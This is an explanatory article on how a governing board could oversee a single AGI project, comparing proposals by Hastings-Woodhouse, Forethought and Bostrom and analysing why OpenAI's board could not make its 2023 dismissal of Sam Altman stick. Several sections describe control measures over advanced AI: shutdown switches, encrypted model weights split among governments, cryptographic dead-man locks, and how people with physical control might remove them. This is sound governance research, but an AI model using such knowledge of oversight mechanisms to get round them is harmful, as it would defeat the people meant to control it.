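# Governing boards for a single AGI project and the lessons of failed company boards

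## What would a governing board of a single AGI project be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary in strictness. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses the term for AI that equals or surpasses people in every cognitive area. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires the system to do nearly all economically useful work, at any skill level, for less than a human would cost (*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, 2026). The choice of definition matters legally because a founding document may attach consequences to the arrival of AGI. The draft treaty in the Forethought note does so, and lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether the threshold has been crossed.

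A single AGI project is one organisation that alone develops the most advanced AI, whether by law or because nobody else can keep up. Several companies compete today, but government action could leave only one project. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. A president might use it to take up so much computing power that no outside company could train a leading model, though she notes disagreement over whether the statute reaches that far. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a commercial route in which the US government could license a single company, or waive competition law so that one company could buy the rest.

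People who study the question disagree about whether this would be wise. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) called the answer very unclear, but tentatively guessed that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. The 2026 note tentatively favours an international project, partly because a monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Whichever view is right, if a single project did exist, somebody would have to supervise the people running it.

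The usual answer is a board, meaning a group with legal authority to direct an organisation and to appoint and dismiss its chief executive.

### Three legal forms

The project could be a private company. Bostrom calls his version "AGI Corp". It would be listed on a stock exchange, and people and governments around the world could buy its shares. Shareholders would elect the directors, but their votes need not be proportional to the money they invested, because Bostrom allows for classes of shares with one, ten or a thousand votes per share.

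The project could be a national agency or a programme under a government's direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses this case for the United States. She proposes a board of civilian technical experts, with binding authority from Congress over key decisions. The president commonly nominates the heads of US agencies and the Senate confirms them, and the board's members would probably be appointed the same way.

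The remaining possibility is an international organisation, in which governments sign a treaty and each sends a representative to the board. Forethought would model the organisation on Intelsat, the treaty consortium that built a worldwide satellite communications network, and would weight each government's vote by its share of the investment.

Whatever its form, the project would have a charter, the founding legal document that sets its purpose, the board's powers and how either can be changed. The rule on changes deserves as much attention as the powers, because a board's veto has little force if the people it restrains can rewrite the charter. A charter can also set an end date. Forethought's draft treaty would be replaced by new arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

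| Legal form | Charter | Who would appoint the board | Who could change the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Articles filed under company law | Shareholders | Usually the board and shareholders together |
| National agency | Statute | In the US, probably the president with the Senate's consent | The legislature |
| International organisation | Treaty | Member governments | Member governments, under the treaty's own rule |

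Real projects might mix these. Forethought's international body would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the technical work, so the treaty organisation and the contractor would each have a board. Bostrom thinks government involvement in AGI Corp could grow into a public-private partnership.

### What a board does

Directors meet at intervals and leave daily management to the chief executive. Their control over that person rests on three powers.

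A board's most drastic power is to choose and dismiss the chief executive. It mainly lets the board respond to decisions the executive has already made. After a dismissal, the organisation has lost a leader, staff may follow, and work stops while the board looks for a successor. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this type of arrangement contingent delegation. A subordinate acts without asking first, and the superior can step in later. Because stepping in has serious downsides, superiors do so only when they discover substantial damage, and they tolerate smaller departures from what they want. Impeachment of a president is one of the paper's examples.

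Boards can also approve or veto decisions before anyone carries them out. In an AGI project, these might include starting a large training run, using a new model inside the project, or giving a model access to more systems. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a board vote at points like these. A veto stops a plan but doesn't produce a better one, so the board still depends on management for alternatives unless it has its own staff.

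A third power is to demand information by calling for documents, questioning employees and commissioning audits. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at fixed intervals, whenever the scale of computing grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a prepared list. They would report to the board and to separate audit and risk teams. Without reporting of this kind, the other two powers are hard to use, because directors who do not know what a model can do have no grounds for stopping it or for dismissing the person who built it.

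These powers separate a governing board from an advisory one. When a governing board and the chief executive disagree, the board's decision binds. An advisory board can only make recommendations, which the chief executive may reject. A board's name is a poor guide to which kind it is, since a "council" may govern and an "oversight board" may only comment. The charter's rules for resolving disagreements are a better guide.

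### Duties and purposes

The law also affects what directors use their powers for. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Company directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, while charity directors owe it in service of the charity's purpose. Whether anyone could owe such a duty to humanity at large is a harder question, and the answer depends on who would be entitled to enforce it.

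A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of others the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Bostrom thinks this form would give AGI Corp more room to sacrifice profit for the public good. He adds that US law already gives ordinary boards considerable room to do so, so the gain may be smaller than the name suggests.

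Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit holds the deciding votes in a company or the right to appoint its directors. A nonprofit has no owners, so its board has a duty to pursue its stated purpose rather than serve investors. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had this kind of structure in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

### Formal and real authority

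The OpenAI board had formal authority, which Aghion and Tirole define as the right to decide, but it lacked real authority, which they define as effective control over decisions. In their theory, one party can have formal authority while another has real authority, mainly because of differences in information. They list a board and its management among the relationships the theory covers.

In the model, a superior, here the board, has the right to choose among several projects that look alike at first. The best one for the board would be worth *B* to it. The manager also has a favourite, which may be the same project. If the manager's favourite goes ahead, the board receives on average a fraction α of *B*, so α measures how far the board's and the manager's interests agree. At least one project would be seriously bad, so a blind choice is dangerous. The board studies the projects and learns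 the truth about them with probability *E*, which takes time and effort *g*(*E*). The manager learns it with probability *e*.

If the board has learned the facts, it picks the project it prefers. If it has not, and the manager has, it approves whatever the manager proposes, since approval brings something on average and guessing might bring disaster. If neither knows, nothing happens. The board's expected gain is therefore

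*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project must choose between two serious plans for testing a new model. The plan the board would want if it knew everything is worth 100 to the board, and the other is worth nothing. The board and the manager favour the same plan 60 per cent of the time. The directors are busy and learn enough to judge the plans in 20 per cent of cases, while the manager, who works at the project, does so in 90 per cent.

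Over 100 such decisions, the board makes an informed choice in 20. In 72, only the manager knows the answer, and the board approves the manager's plan. In the remaining eight, nobody knows enough to act. The manager has therefore settled 72 of the 100 decisions, even though the board never lost a vote and no one broke a rule. In about 29 of those 72, the board approved a plan it would have rejected if it had known more. The board's average gain, before the cost of its own inquiries, is 63.2 out of a possible 100.

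In the model, if the directors work harder, the manager has less reason to investigate, because a well-informed board may overrule the manager's plans. Suppose the directors learn the truth in 60 per cent of cases. If nothing else changed, the gain would rise to 81.6. But if the manager's success rate falls in proportion, from 90 to 45 per cent, the gain is only 70.8, and 22 decisions in 100 now end with nothing done. Aghion and Tirole regard this loss of initiative as a real drawback of close supervision, and in most businesses it is. The directors of an AGI project might accept it if they feared haste more than delay.

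Several other results apply to such a board. When a decision is urgent, the superior has less time to investigate and is more likely to approve what the subordinate proposes. A superior with too many matters to watch loses control of each. Where several superiors with different aims share authority, as the governments behind an international project would, a subordinate may be able to play them off against one another, although rivalry can also give each of them a reason to investigate for itself. A subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's has reason to withhold information that would make investigating easier, so a board can expect the managers it has most cause to worry about to volunteer the least.

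Aghion and Tirole note an important exception to the rubber stamp in a footnote. In their basic model, an uninformed board approves a manager's proposal because it never leaves the board worse off than doing nothing. If one of the manager's possible proposals would do harm, and the manager can supply evidence that others can check, the board can refuse everything until the evidence rules out the harmful plan. The board's ignorance then matters much less. Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme relies on the same logic. Before the board allowed the next step, technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the step is acceptably safe. She concedes that nobody can yet build a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Without checkable evidence, the board must either stop the work or trust the people doing it.

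All this is theory, and real authority is difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole observe that counting how often a board overrules its managers is not a reliable measure, because managers hold back plans they expect the board to reject. A board that has never vetoed a plan may have managers who fear its veto, or it may not be paying attention.

### Why a sole developer raises the stakes

A board is one of many restraints on an ordinary company. Customers who distrust the company can buy elsewhere, employees who object to its conduct can join a competitor, and a badly run company loses ground to better ones. Bostrom notes that competition among several AGI companies would reduce each one's power to shape AGI's effects on the world. This includes the power to hold back, because if one company refused to build a harmful but profitable product, another could build it. A sole developer would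 have more freedom to be cautious or to abuse its power, and which it did would depend much more on its internal controls.

The project would still face some outside restraint, though how much would depend on which of the three legal forms it took. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company would still face a government with far greater force, which could monitor the company and take it over. A government's own project would not face that check at home. Legislatures and courts could in principle restrain it, but secrecy can stop them from doing so. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that Harry Truman did not know of it while he was vice president. In an international project, the member governments could check one another, mostly through the board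 itself.

Someone also has to decide what aims and rules the AGI follows, what happens where those rules are unclear, and who may change them. Forethought considers the governing board the obvious choice to have the final say. If AGI then quickly led to systems far beyond human ability, which the note treats as speculative but worth planning for, whoever had the final say might hold more power than any government. Forethought doubts that a company's board would keep the final say. A chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them, or ignore them once the AGI was working.

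Even if a charter gives a board every formal power described here, the chief executive would still control the staff, the information and the computers. The board might therefore not be able to overrule leaders who are determined to have their way.

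## What boards have been proposed for such a project?

Each of the three legal forms has at least one detailed board proposal, and the proposals differ in what a board is expected to do. For a US government project, Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who can judge technical evidence. For an international project, Forethought wants governments to restrain one another, and especially to restrain the United States. For a private company, Bostrom relies on wide ownership and on company law that courts already know how to apply.

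| Design | Who appoints the board | Who votes | What needs a supermajority | What the board may not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Probably the president, with the Senate's consent | The expert members | Passing any of four checkpoints; resuming training after a pause | How the government uses AI for strategic purposes |
| Forethought | Governments with more than 1 per cent of the investment | Governments, in proportion to their equity | Choice of contractor, limits on the AI's basic rules, deployment, release of models, enforcement, treaty changes | No subject is off limits, but the treaty promises not to use AI against the sovereignty of countries in good standing |
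| Bostrom | Shareholders, whose shares may carry unequal votes | Directors | Not specified | Anything the host government forbids |

### A board of experts created by Congress

The members of Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors who work on site. They would do most of their work at four checkpoints in a model's life. The first comes after the plans for a training run are final but before training begins. The second comes between pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, which adjusts its behaviour and adds safety features. The third comes before the project uses the model itself, for example to speed up its research. The board could approve some of these uses and refuse others. The fourth recurs whenever someone wants to give the model more data, more computing power or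 access to another system.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present their safety case, and a separate risk team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome that might result from continuing to the next checkpoint. The board would decide how much risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this from nuclear regulation, where reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new evaluation technique.

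She doesn't specify the size of the board or of the supermajority. If the board had five members and a two-thirds rule, four would have to agree, so any two could stop the project. That would suit people who fear a premature step more than a delay, but it would also give a president in a hurry a strong motive to nominate people who would reliably say yes.

She considers three civilian boards that the US has put in charge of dangerous technology or asked for advice about it. The Interim Committee, formed within the Manhattan Project in 1945, advised the president on nuclear energy. It is a precedent for civilian leadership of work with great military importance, but its scientists had little power. The four physicists on its advisory panel were not full members of the committee, and nobody had to follow their recommendations. She writes that the government created the panel partly to appease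 scientists who feared American first use of the bomb and an arms race with the Soviet Union. Many scientists on the project later rejected the panel's view that the US should use the bomb against Japan. In her design, experts would be full members and their decisions would be binding.

Hastings-Woodhouse would borrow the appointment rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. As she describes them, the president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. She would not copy the board's powers, because the department can reject the board's recommendations, although it must answer them and open its facilities to the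 board.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to what she wants, since its five commissioners make binding rules. But its founding statute doesn't require them to have any particular expertise. The commission also delegates oversight of 54 nuclear power plants to nearly 3,000 employees, while the commissioners themselves mainly settle disputes and appeals. An AGI project would have many small training runs but only one leading model at a time, and she thinks a board could rule on that model directly.

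The experts would be harder to find than in nuclear safety, which has an established profession. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they saw the risk. She would therefore choose members for their understanding of how people might lose control of AI or badly misuse it, rather than for their publications in machine learning. Candidates might come from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Opponents could object that this test fills the board with people who are already worried. Supporters could reply that nobody would staff a nuclear safety board with people unfamiliar with meltdowns. Qualified candidates may also be scarce, because a single project might already have recruited most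 of the people who understand its models.

The board would have no say over what the government does with a model that is safe to run. It could order a halt, but other officials would decide whether to negotiate with a rival country afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board in this way to keep a handful of experts from gaining too much power, and she concedes that the boundary is blurred. Fear of falling behind a rival may change how much risk the members accept. If the project used a model to forecast a rival's behaviour, the board could check whether the model invented facts, but the rival's reaction to being forecast is a political matter. Because of this limit, a model that reliably followed instructions might pass every checkpoint even if the danger lay in the officials who gave them.

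### A board of governments

Forethought's proposed organisation would begin with nine countries. Five, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to producing advanced chips. Votes would be based on equity. The US would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train very large models without permission nor attack members. The remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would vote.

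Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the US could decide them alone. Forethought accepts this because it thinks the most likely alternative is an AGI project that the US dominates anyway. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes, so the US would need support from other members.

Since 52 per cent is well short of two-thirds, the US appears to need allies for a major decision. Whether it really would depends on who buys the shares for sale, because shares in private hands drop out of the vote. The following calculation uses Forethought's figures but is not in its note. If companies and individuals buy the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity carries votes, and the American share of the vote is

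52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent.

The US would then pass the two-thirds threshold on its own. It would fall below it if other countries bought slightly more than one percentage point of the equity for sale. The US would also have the same 67.5 per cent before anyone had bought those shares, unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total.

It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing would carry votes. Split among most of the world's countries, it would leave nearly every recipient well below the 1 per cent of investment that earns a board seat. If those shares don't vote, and private buyers take all the shares for sale, the US share of the votes rises to 52 ÷ 67, or 77.6 per cent. Other countries would then have to buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points for sale to bring the US below two-thirds.

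Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. The US would therefore have to persuade five of the other eight, whatever its share of the votes. The governance text of the draft treaty leaves that condition out. This may be an oversight, since Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The omission would still matter if negotiators used the text, because treaty amendments count as major decisions, and a country with two-thirds of the votes could therefore amend the treaty alone.

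The original Intelsat guarded against this with a different voting rule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the US began with about 60 per cent of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964. Votes were allocated by expected use of the system, and the US was the largest user of international telephony. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which added US traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The US share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 per cent.

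For fourteen kinds of important decision, the agreements required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the US needed partners however large its own share became. If members had not agreed within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the European governments could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice most decisions were unanimous, but the rules may still have influenced them, since governments that know how a vote would go may settle beforehand.

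The US also had an advantage outside the voting rules, because Comsat, a private American company with some directors appointed by the president, managed the satellite system. The permanent agreement, which opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in 1973, transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself over several years and limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes.

Under the 1971 agreement, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, has published online, the new board's governors first had to try for unanimity. If they failed, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. A governor with 40 per cent of the votes could therefore block a proposal under the first rule, but the others could still pass it under the second unless at least three of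 them also opposed it. Five or more members from the same region could share a governor even if their combined investment was tiny, up to a limit of five such governors.

Forethought's draft treaty has no equivalent of these head counts. Adding one, or restoring the condition about founding members, would fix the arithmetic without adding much complexity. Getting the US to agree might be harder. In the 1960s all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the US accepted less influence later in exchange for early control. Forethought notes that the US may be less willing to make a similar deal if it expects its dominance in AI to grow. The plan to negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of AGI might then leave the hardest negotiations until the allies have the least leverage.

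Some proposals instead follow the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would have governments jointly run a laboratory to develop AGI. Bostrom thinks such a project might be fairer to the world than a purely American one and more acceptable to rival powers. He also expects it to be slow to set up, expensive for governments and hard to protect from spies, since its staff would come from many countries. His comparison doesn't specify how the laboratory's board would vote, which could determine whether the US joined. American officials kept the satellite negotiations out of the United Nations in 1962 partly because they expected developing countries to favour one vote per country.

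### A board elected by shareholders

Bostrom would let even America's rivals buy shares in AGI Corp, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. He suggests that shares with extra votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and that founders and other important parties might receive shares with 1,000 votes each. Such shares could leave a widely owned company with a board that answers to very few people. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

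He says much less about the board itself. The charter might require it to meet more often than a large company's board normally does, and might give it resources for internal oversight. He doesn't list the decisions that would need its approval or the qualifications its members should have.

This design relies more on the host government, which could forbid a product or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom calls this a kind of dual veto, since either the company or the government could block a dangerous plan. How much this helps depends on how independent the two are. He also thinks that AI might advance too fast for ordinary regulation, and that the government might then need to work unusually closely with the company, for instance by placing representatives inside it. That could make the government less independent, because officials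 who have helped make the company's plans may be slow to veto them.

One objection is that shareholders would not represent humanity as a whole. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half the world's wealth, and people in poor countries could buy very little influence over a technology that would affect them as much as anyone. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but compares it with a US government project, which would exclude the roughly 95.8 per cent of the world's population who are not American from ownership and control. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

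He uses the Gini coefficient to support the comparison. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for world wealth at about 0.89 and guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. For a US government project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, which is more unequal than either.

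This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a national project for the sake of fairness, but it is a stronger argument about who would get the money than about who would have control. The share ownership estimate covers shares in general, and AGI Corp's votes could be far more concentrated if a few people held the 1,000-vote shares. Even when all shares have equal votes, savers often leave the voting to fund managers. Three firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500 index. Bostrom compares these firms to elected representatives, but citizens don't have to buy their votes, and a saver's influence grows with the size of the investment.

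The result also depends on the alternative he chose. A project run jointly by many governments would include far more people than a US project, and he grants that it might be fairer. He objects mainly that governments would take too long to agree on it and that it might not keep up with competitors. Anyone who thinks an international project is achievable has little reason to accept these objections.

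### Enforcing a refusal

Every one of these designs gives the board or its allies some legal ground to object if the project's leaders start a training run that the board has refused to allow. The designs are much vaguer about how anyone would stop the computers running it.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, a member of the technical staff who suspected serious danger could have a run halted at once by asking a designated colleague. The president could order a halt through the same person, and the board would have the final word on whether to resume. These arrangements work well if someone inside the project wants to stop and the others only have to comply. They help less if the president wants to continue, because the government directly controls the project, including its staff and data centres. In her chapters on pauses and on the board, she doesn't explain who would carry out the board's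 decision against a president's order. She also doesn't limit the grounds on which the president could remove a board member, or give the board the power to dismiss the head of the project, which is the main power company directors have over a chief executive.

Forethought proposes physical means of enforcement, mainly to stop the US from taking over the project once it has succeeded. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the organisation would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

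These devices would make a refusal much harder to ignore, but the founding governments would control them, not the board. A board that refused a run would still have to persuade governments to act on its decision. The draft treaty omits both the switches and the divided weights. It makes enforcement a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, and doesn't bar the accused country from voting. With at least 52 per cent of the votes, the US could block enforcement against itself. In its earlier study of Intelsat, Forethought left open whether anyone could enforce such commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

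The board of governments would also have only indirect control over the people building AGI, because they would work for a contractor. The draft treaty helps by giving the organisation ownership of the models, so a dismissed company would have no right to keep them. But choosing the contractor is another major decision. If replacing the contractor counted as the same kind of decision, the US could stop the other members from dismissing a company.

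AGI Corp's directors could dismiss their chief executive under ordinary company law, and a willing government could back them with its own powers. Bostrom also describes a technical lock to protect foreign investors. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to sign regular messages to the data centres. If too few messages arrived, the computers would stop. The rule could allow any two-thirds of the countries to halt the company while preventing any one country from doing so alone.

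A charter could give such keys to the directors, though neither Bostrom nor Forethought suggests this. A run would then continue only while enough directors kept approving it, so the chief executive could not rely on their silence. This arrangement has serious drawbacks, since a few directors could shut down systems that many people depended on, and anyone who wanted a run to continue would have reason to threaten the keyholders. People with physical control of the computers might also manage to remove the lock.

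## Why could OpenAI's board not make its 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman last?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. No court intervened, and nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss him.

### What the board controlled

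OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could accept investors' money, with a cap on their returns, because training large models cost far more than donors were giving. The nonprofit stayed in charge. OpenAI (2023) called it the governing body for all OpenAI activities in the announcement of Altman's dismissal. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, wrote that the nonprofit had full management control of the company. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but no investor, including Microsoft, had a board seat.

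OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" in its Charter, a published statement of principles. Its founding legal document is a separate certificate of incorporation, which Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) cite in their study of OpenAI's legal structure.

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no shares in OpenAI, so they had nothing to gain personally from a higher valuation.

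The board had six members, so dismissing Altman required four votes. Because Altman and Brockman were likely to vote against it, the other four members all had to agree, including Sutskever, who worked for Altman.

### Five days in November

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when he joined a video call on the Friday. Sutskever told him he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. The exchange appears in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), in which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retells *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews.

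The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted a seamless transition. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023), and three senior researchers followed that night.

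The remaining executives demanded an explanation and then pressed the directors to resign. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. The lawyer argued that the directors would breach their duties if the company fell apart. Toner answered that its collapse could be consistent with the mission. Her remark soon leaked, and many employees took it to mean that the board was willing to destroy the company.

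Talks about Altman's return took up the weekend. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, but it did not happen. Murati wanted Altman back, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.

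On Monday most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of 800 employees had signed, while other press counts that week passed 700 out of about 770. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired only three days earlier, also signed.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. A week later, OpenAI confirmed it and announced a new initial board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and the new directors promised an independent review.

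Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. The board gave way before the staff had to carry out their threat to leave, so nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

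WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, and that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. The decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

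People often mistake that last finding for an acquittal. Few kinds of conduct oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive. Most dismissals are discretionary, so a director could accept the finding in full and still think that Altman should have gone. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found his predecessors acted in good faith, which is more generous to them than many later accounts have been.

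The review also had limits. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the firm, and both owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary, and on the same day the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that the company had not released the full report or explained the basis for concluding that the dismissal was unnecessary.

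### How strong was the case against Altman?

Altman's return would be easy to explain if the directors had little reason to dismiss him. Toner has given the fullest account of their reasons. She said that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her best-known example, that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said that Altman hadn't told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

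In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contested features of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A director later found that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists this among the reasons the board came to distrust him.

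In October 2023 two executives brought the board their own allegations about Altman. Toner said that executives had described "psychological abuse" under Altman (Zeff, 2024). Fortune (2025) named Murati and Sutskever among the executives who had questioned whether he was suitable for his job.

In an October 2025 deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't show it to Altman because he expected him to suppress the complaints. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

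The deposition also showed that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati and that Sutskever had not checked some of its accusations with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The outside directors were therefore relying partly on one executive's summary of another's evidence. Both executives signed the letter asking for Altman's return, which left the board without its main witnesses.

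Similar complaints about Altman predate 2023. After OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft in 2019, some members of a research team led by Dario Amodei thought that Microsoft had obtained more access to the technology than Altman had described to them, according to 中国企业家杂志. In Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the New Yorker's reporters describe memos by Amodei, Sutskever and others as an accumulation of alleged deceptions. Sutskever and Amodei each later founded a competing company, which gives both a reason to think badly of Altman. But people with different grievances made much the same complaint several years apart, which is harder to attribute to a single quarrel.

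Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and other colleagues his best understanding of events. He began by writing that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the opening of the email from the court record. Scott was right about the conflict, but it doesn't explain why the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman.

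Altman's defenders have reasonable answers to several of the charges. ChatGPT added a chat interface to a type of model that OpenAI already offered to developers, and the company released it as a research preview without expecting it to become so popular. A chief executive might not think to warn the board about a launch like that. OpenAI has said that Altman had no financial interest in the startup fund. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* takes her claims one at a time, which is fair because failing to tell the board about a product is very different from making a false statement about a safety approval. Nobody has published evidence that Altman stole from the company or falsified its accounts.

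Toner's reply is that the board needed to be able to trust its chief executive and was not conducting a trial. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in the interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the directors weren't getting the information they needed and couldn't do their job without that trust. This is a serious argument for a board with no staff of its own, because it loses its real authority when the chief executive misleads it.

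The board's case justified a dismissal but was poorly suited to persuading a hostile audience, because it consisted of many incidents, most of them small, and some rested on confidential sources. This weakness cannot have caused the revolt directly, though, because almost no one who signed the letter had seen the evidence.

### Silence and poor preparation

The directors told almost nobody about their plan and gave almost no explanation afterwards. The evening before the announcement, Murati learned that she would be interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had only minutes of warning. O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press report the next morning gave the board's own phrase about candour as the reason for the dismissal. Scott's email suggests that Microsoft was still working out on Sunday what had happened.

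The directors kept their plan secret because Altman could have lobbied them and the staff if he had heard of it, and one lost vote would have ended the plan. Their silence after the vote is harder to defend, although they had confidential sources to protect, including Murati. Hagey found that they had counted on her to calm the staff. When she joined the revolt instead, they could not easily reveal how much of the evidence she had supplied.

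The directors also misjudged how employees would react. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. WilmerHale found that the directors had not anticipated that the dismissal would destabilize the company. This explanation has the best support because people on both sides of the dispute accept it.

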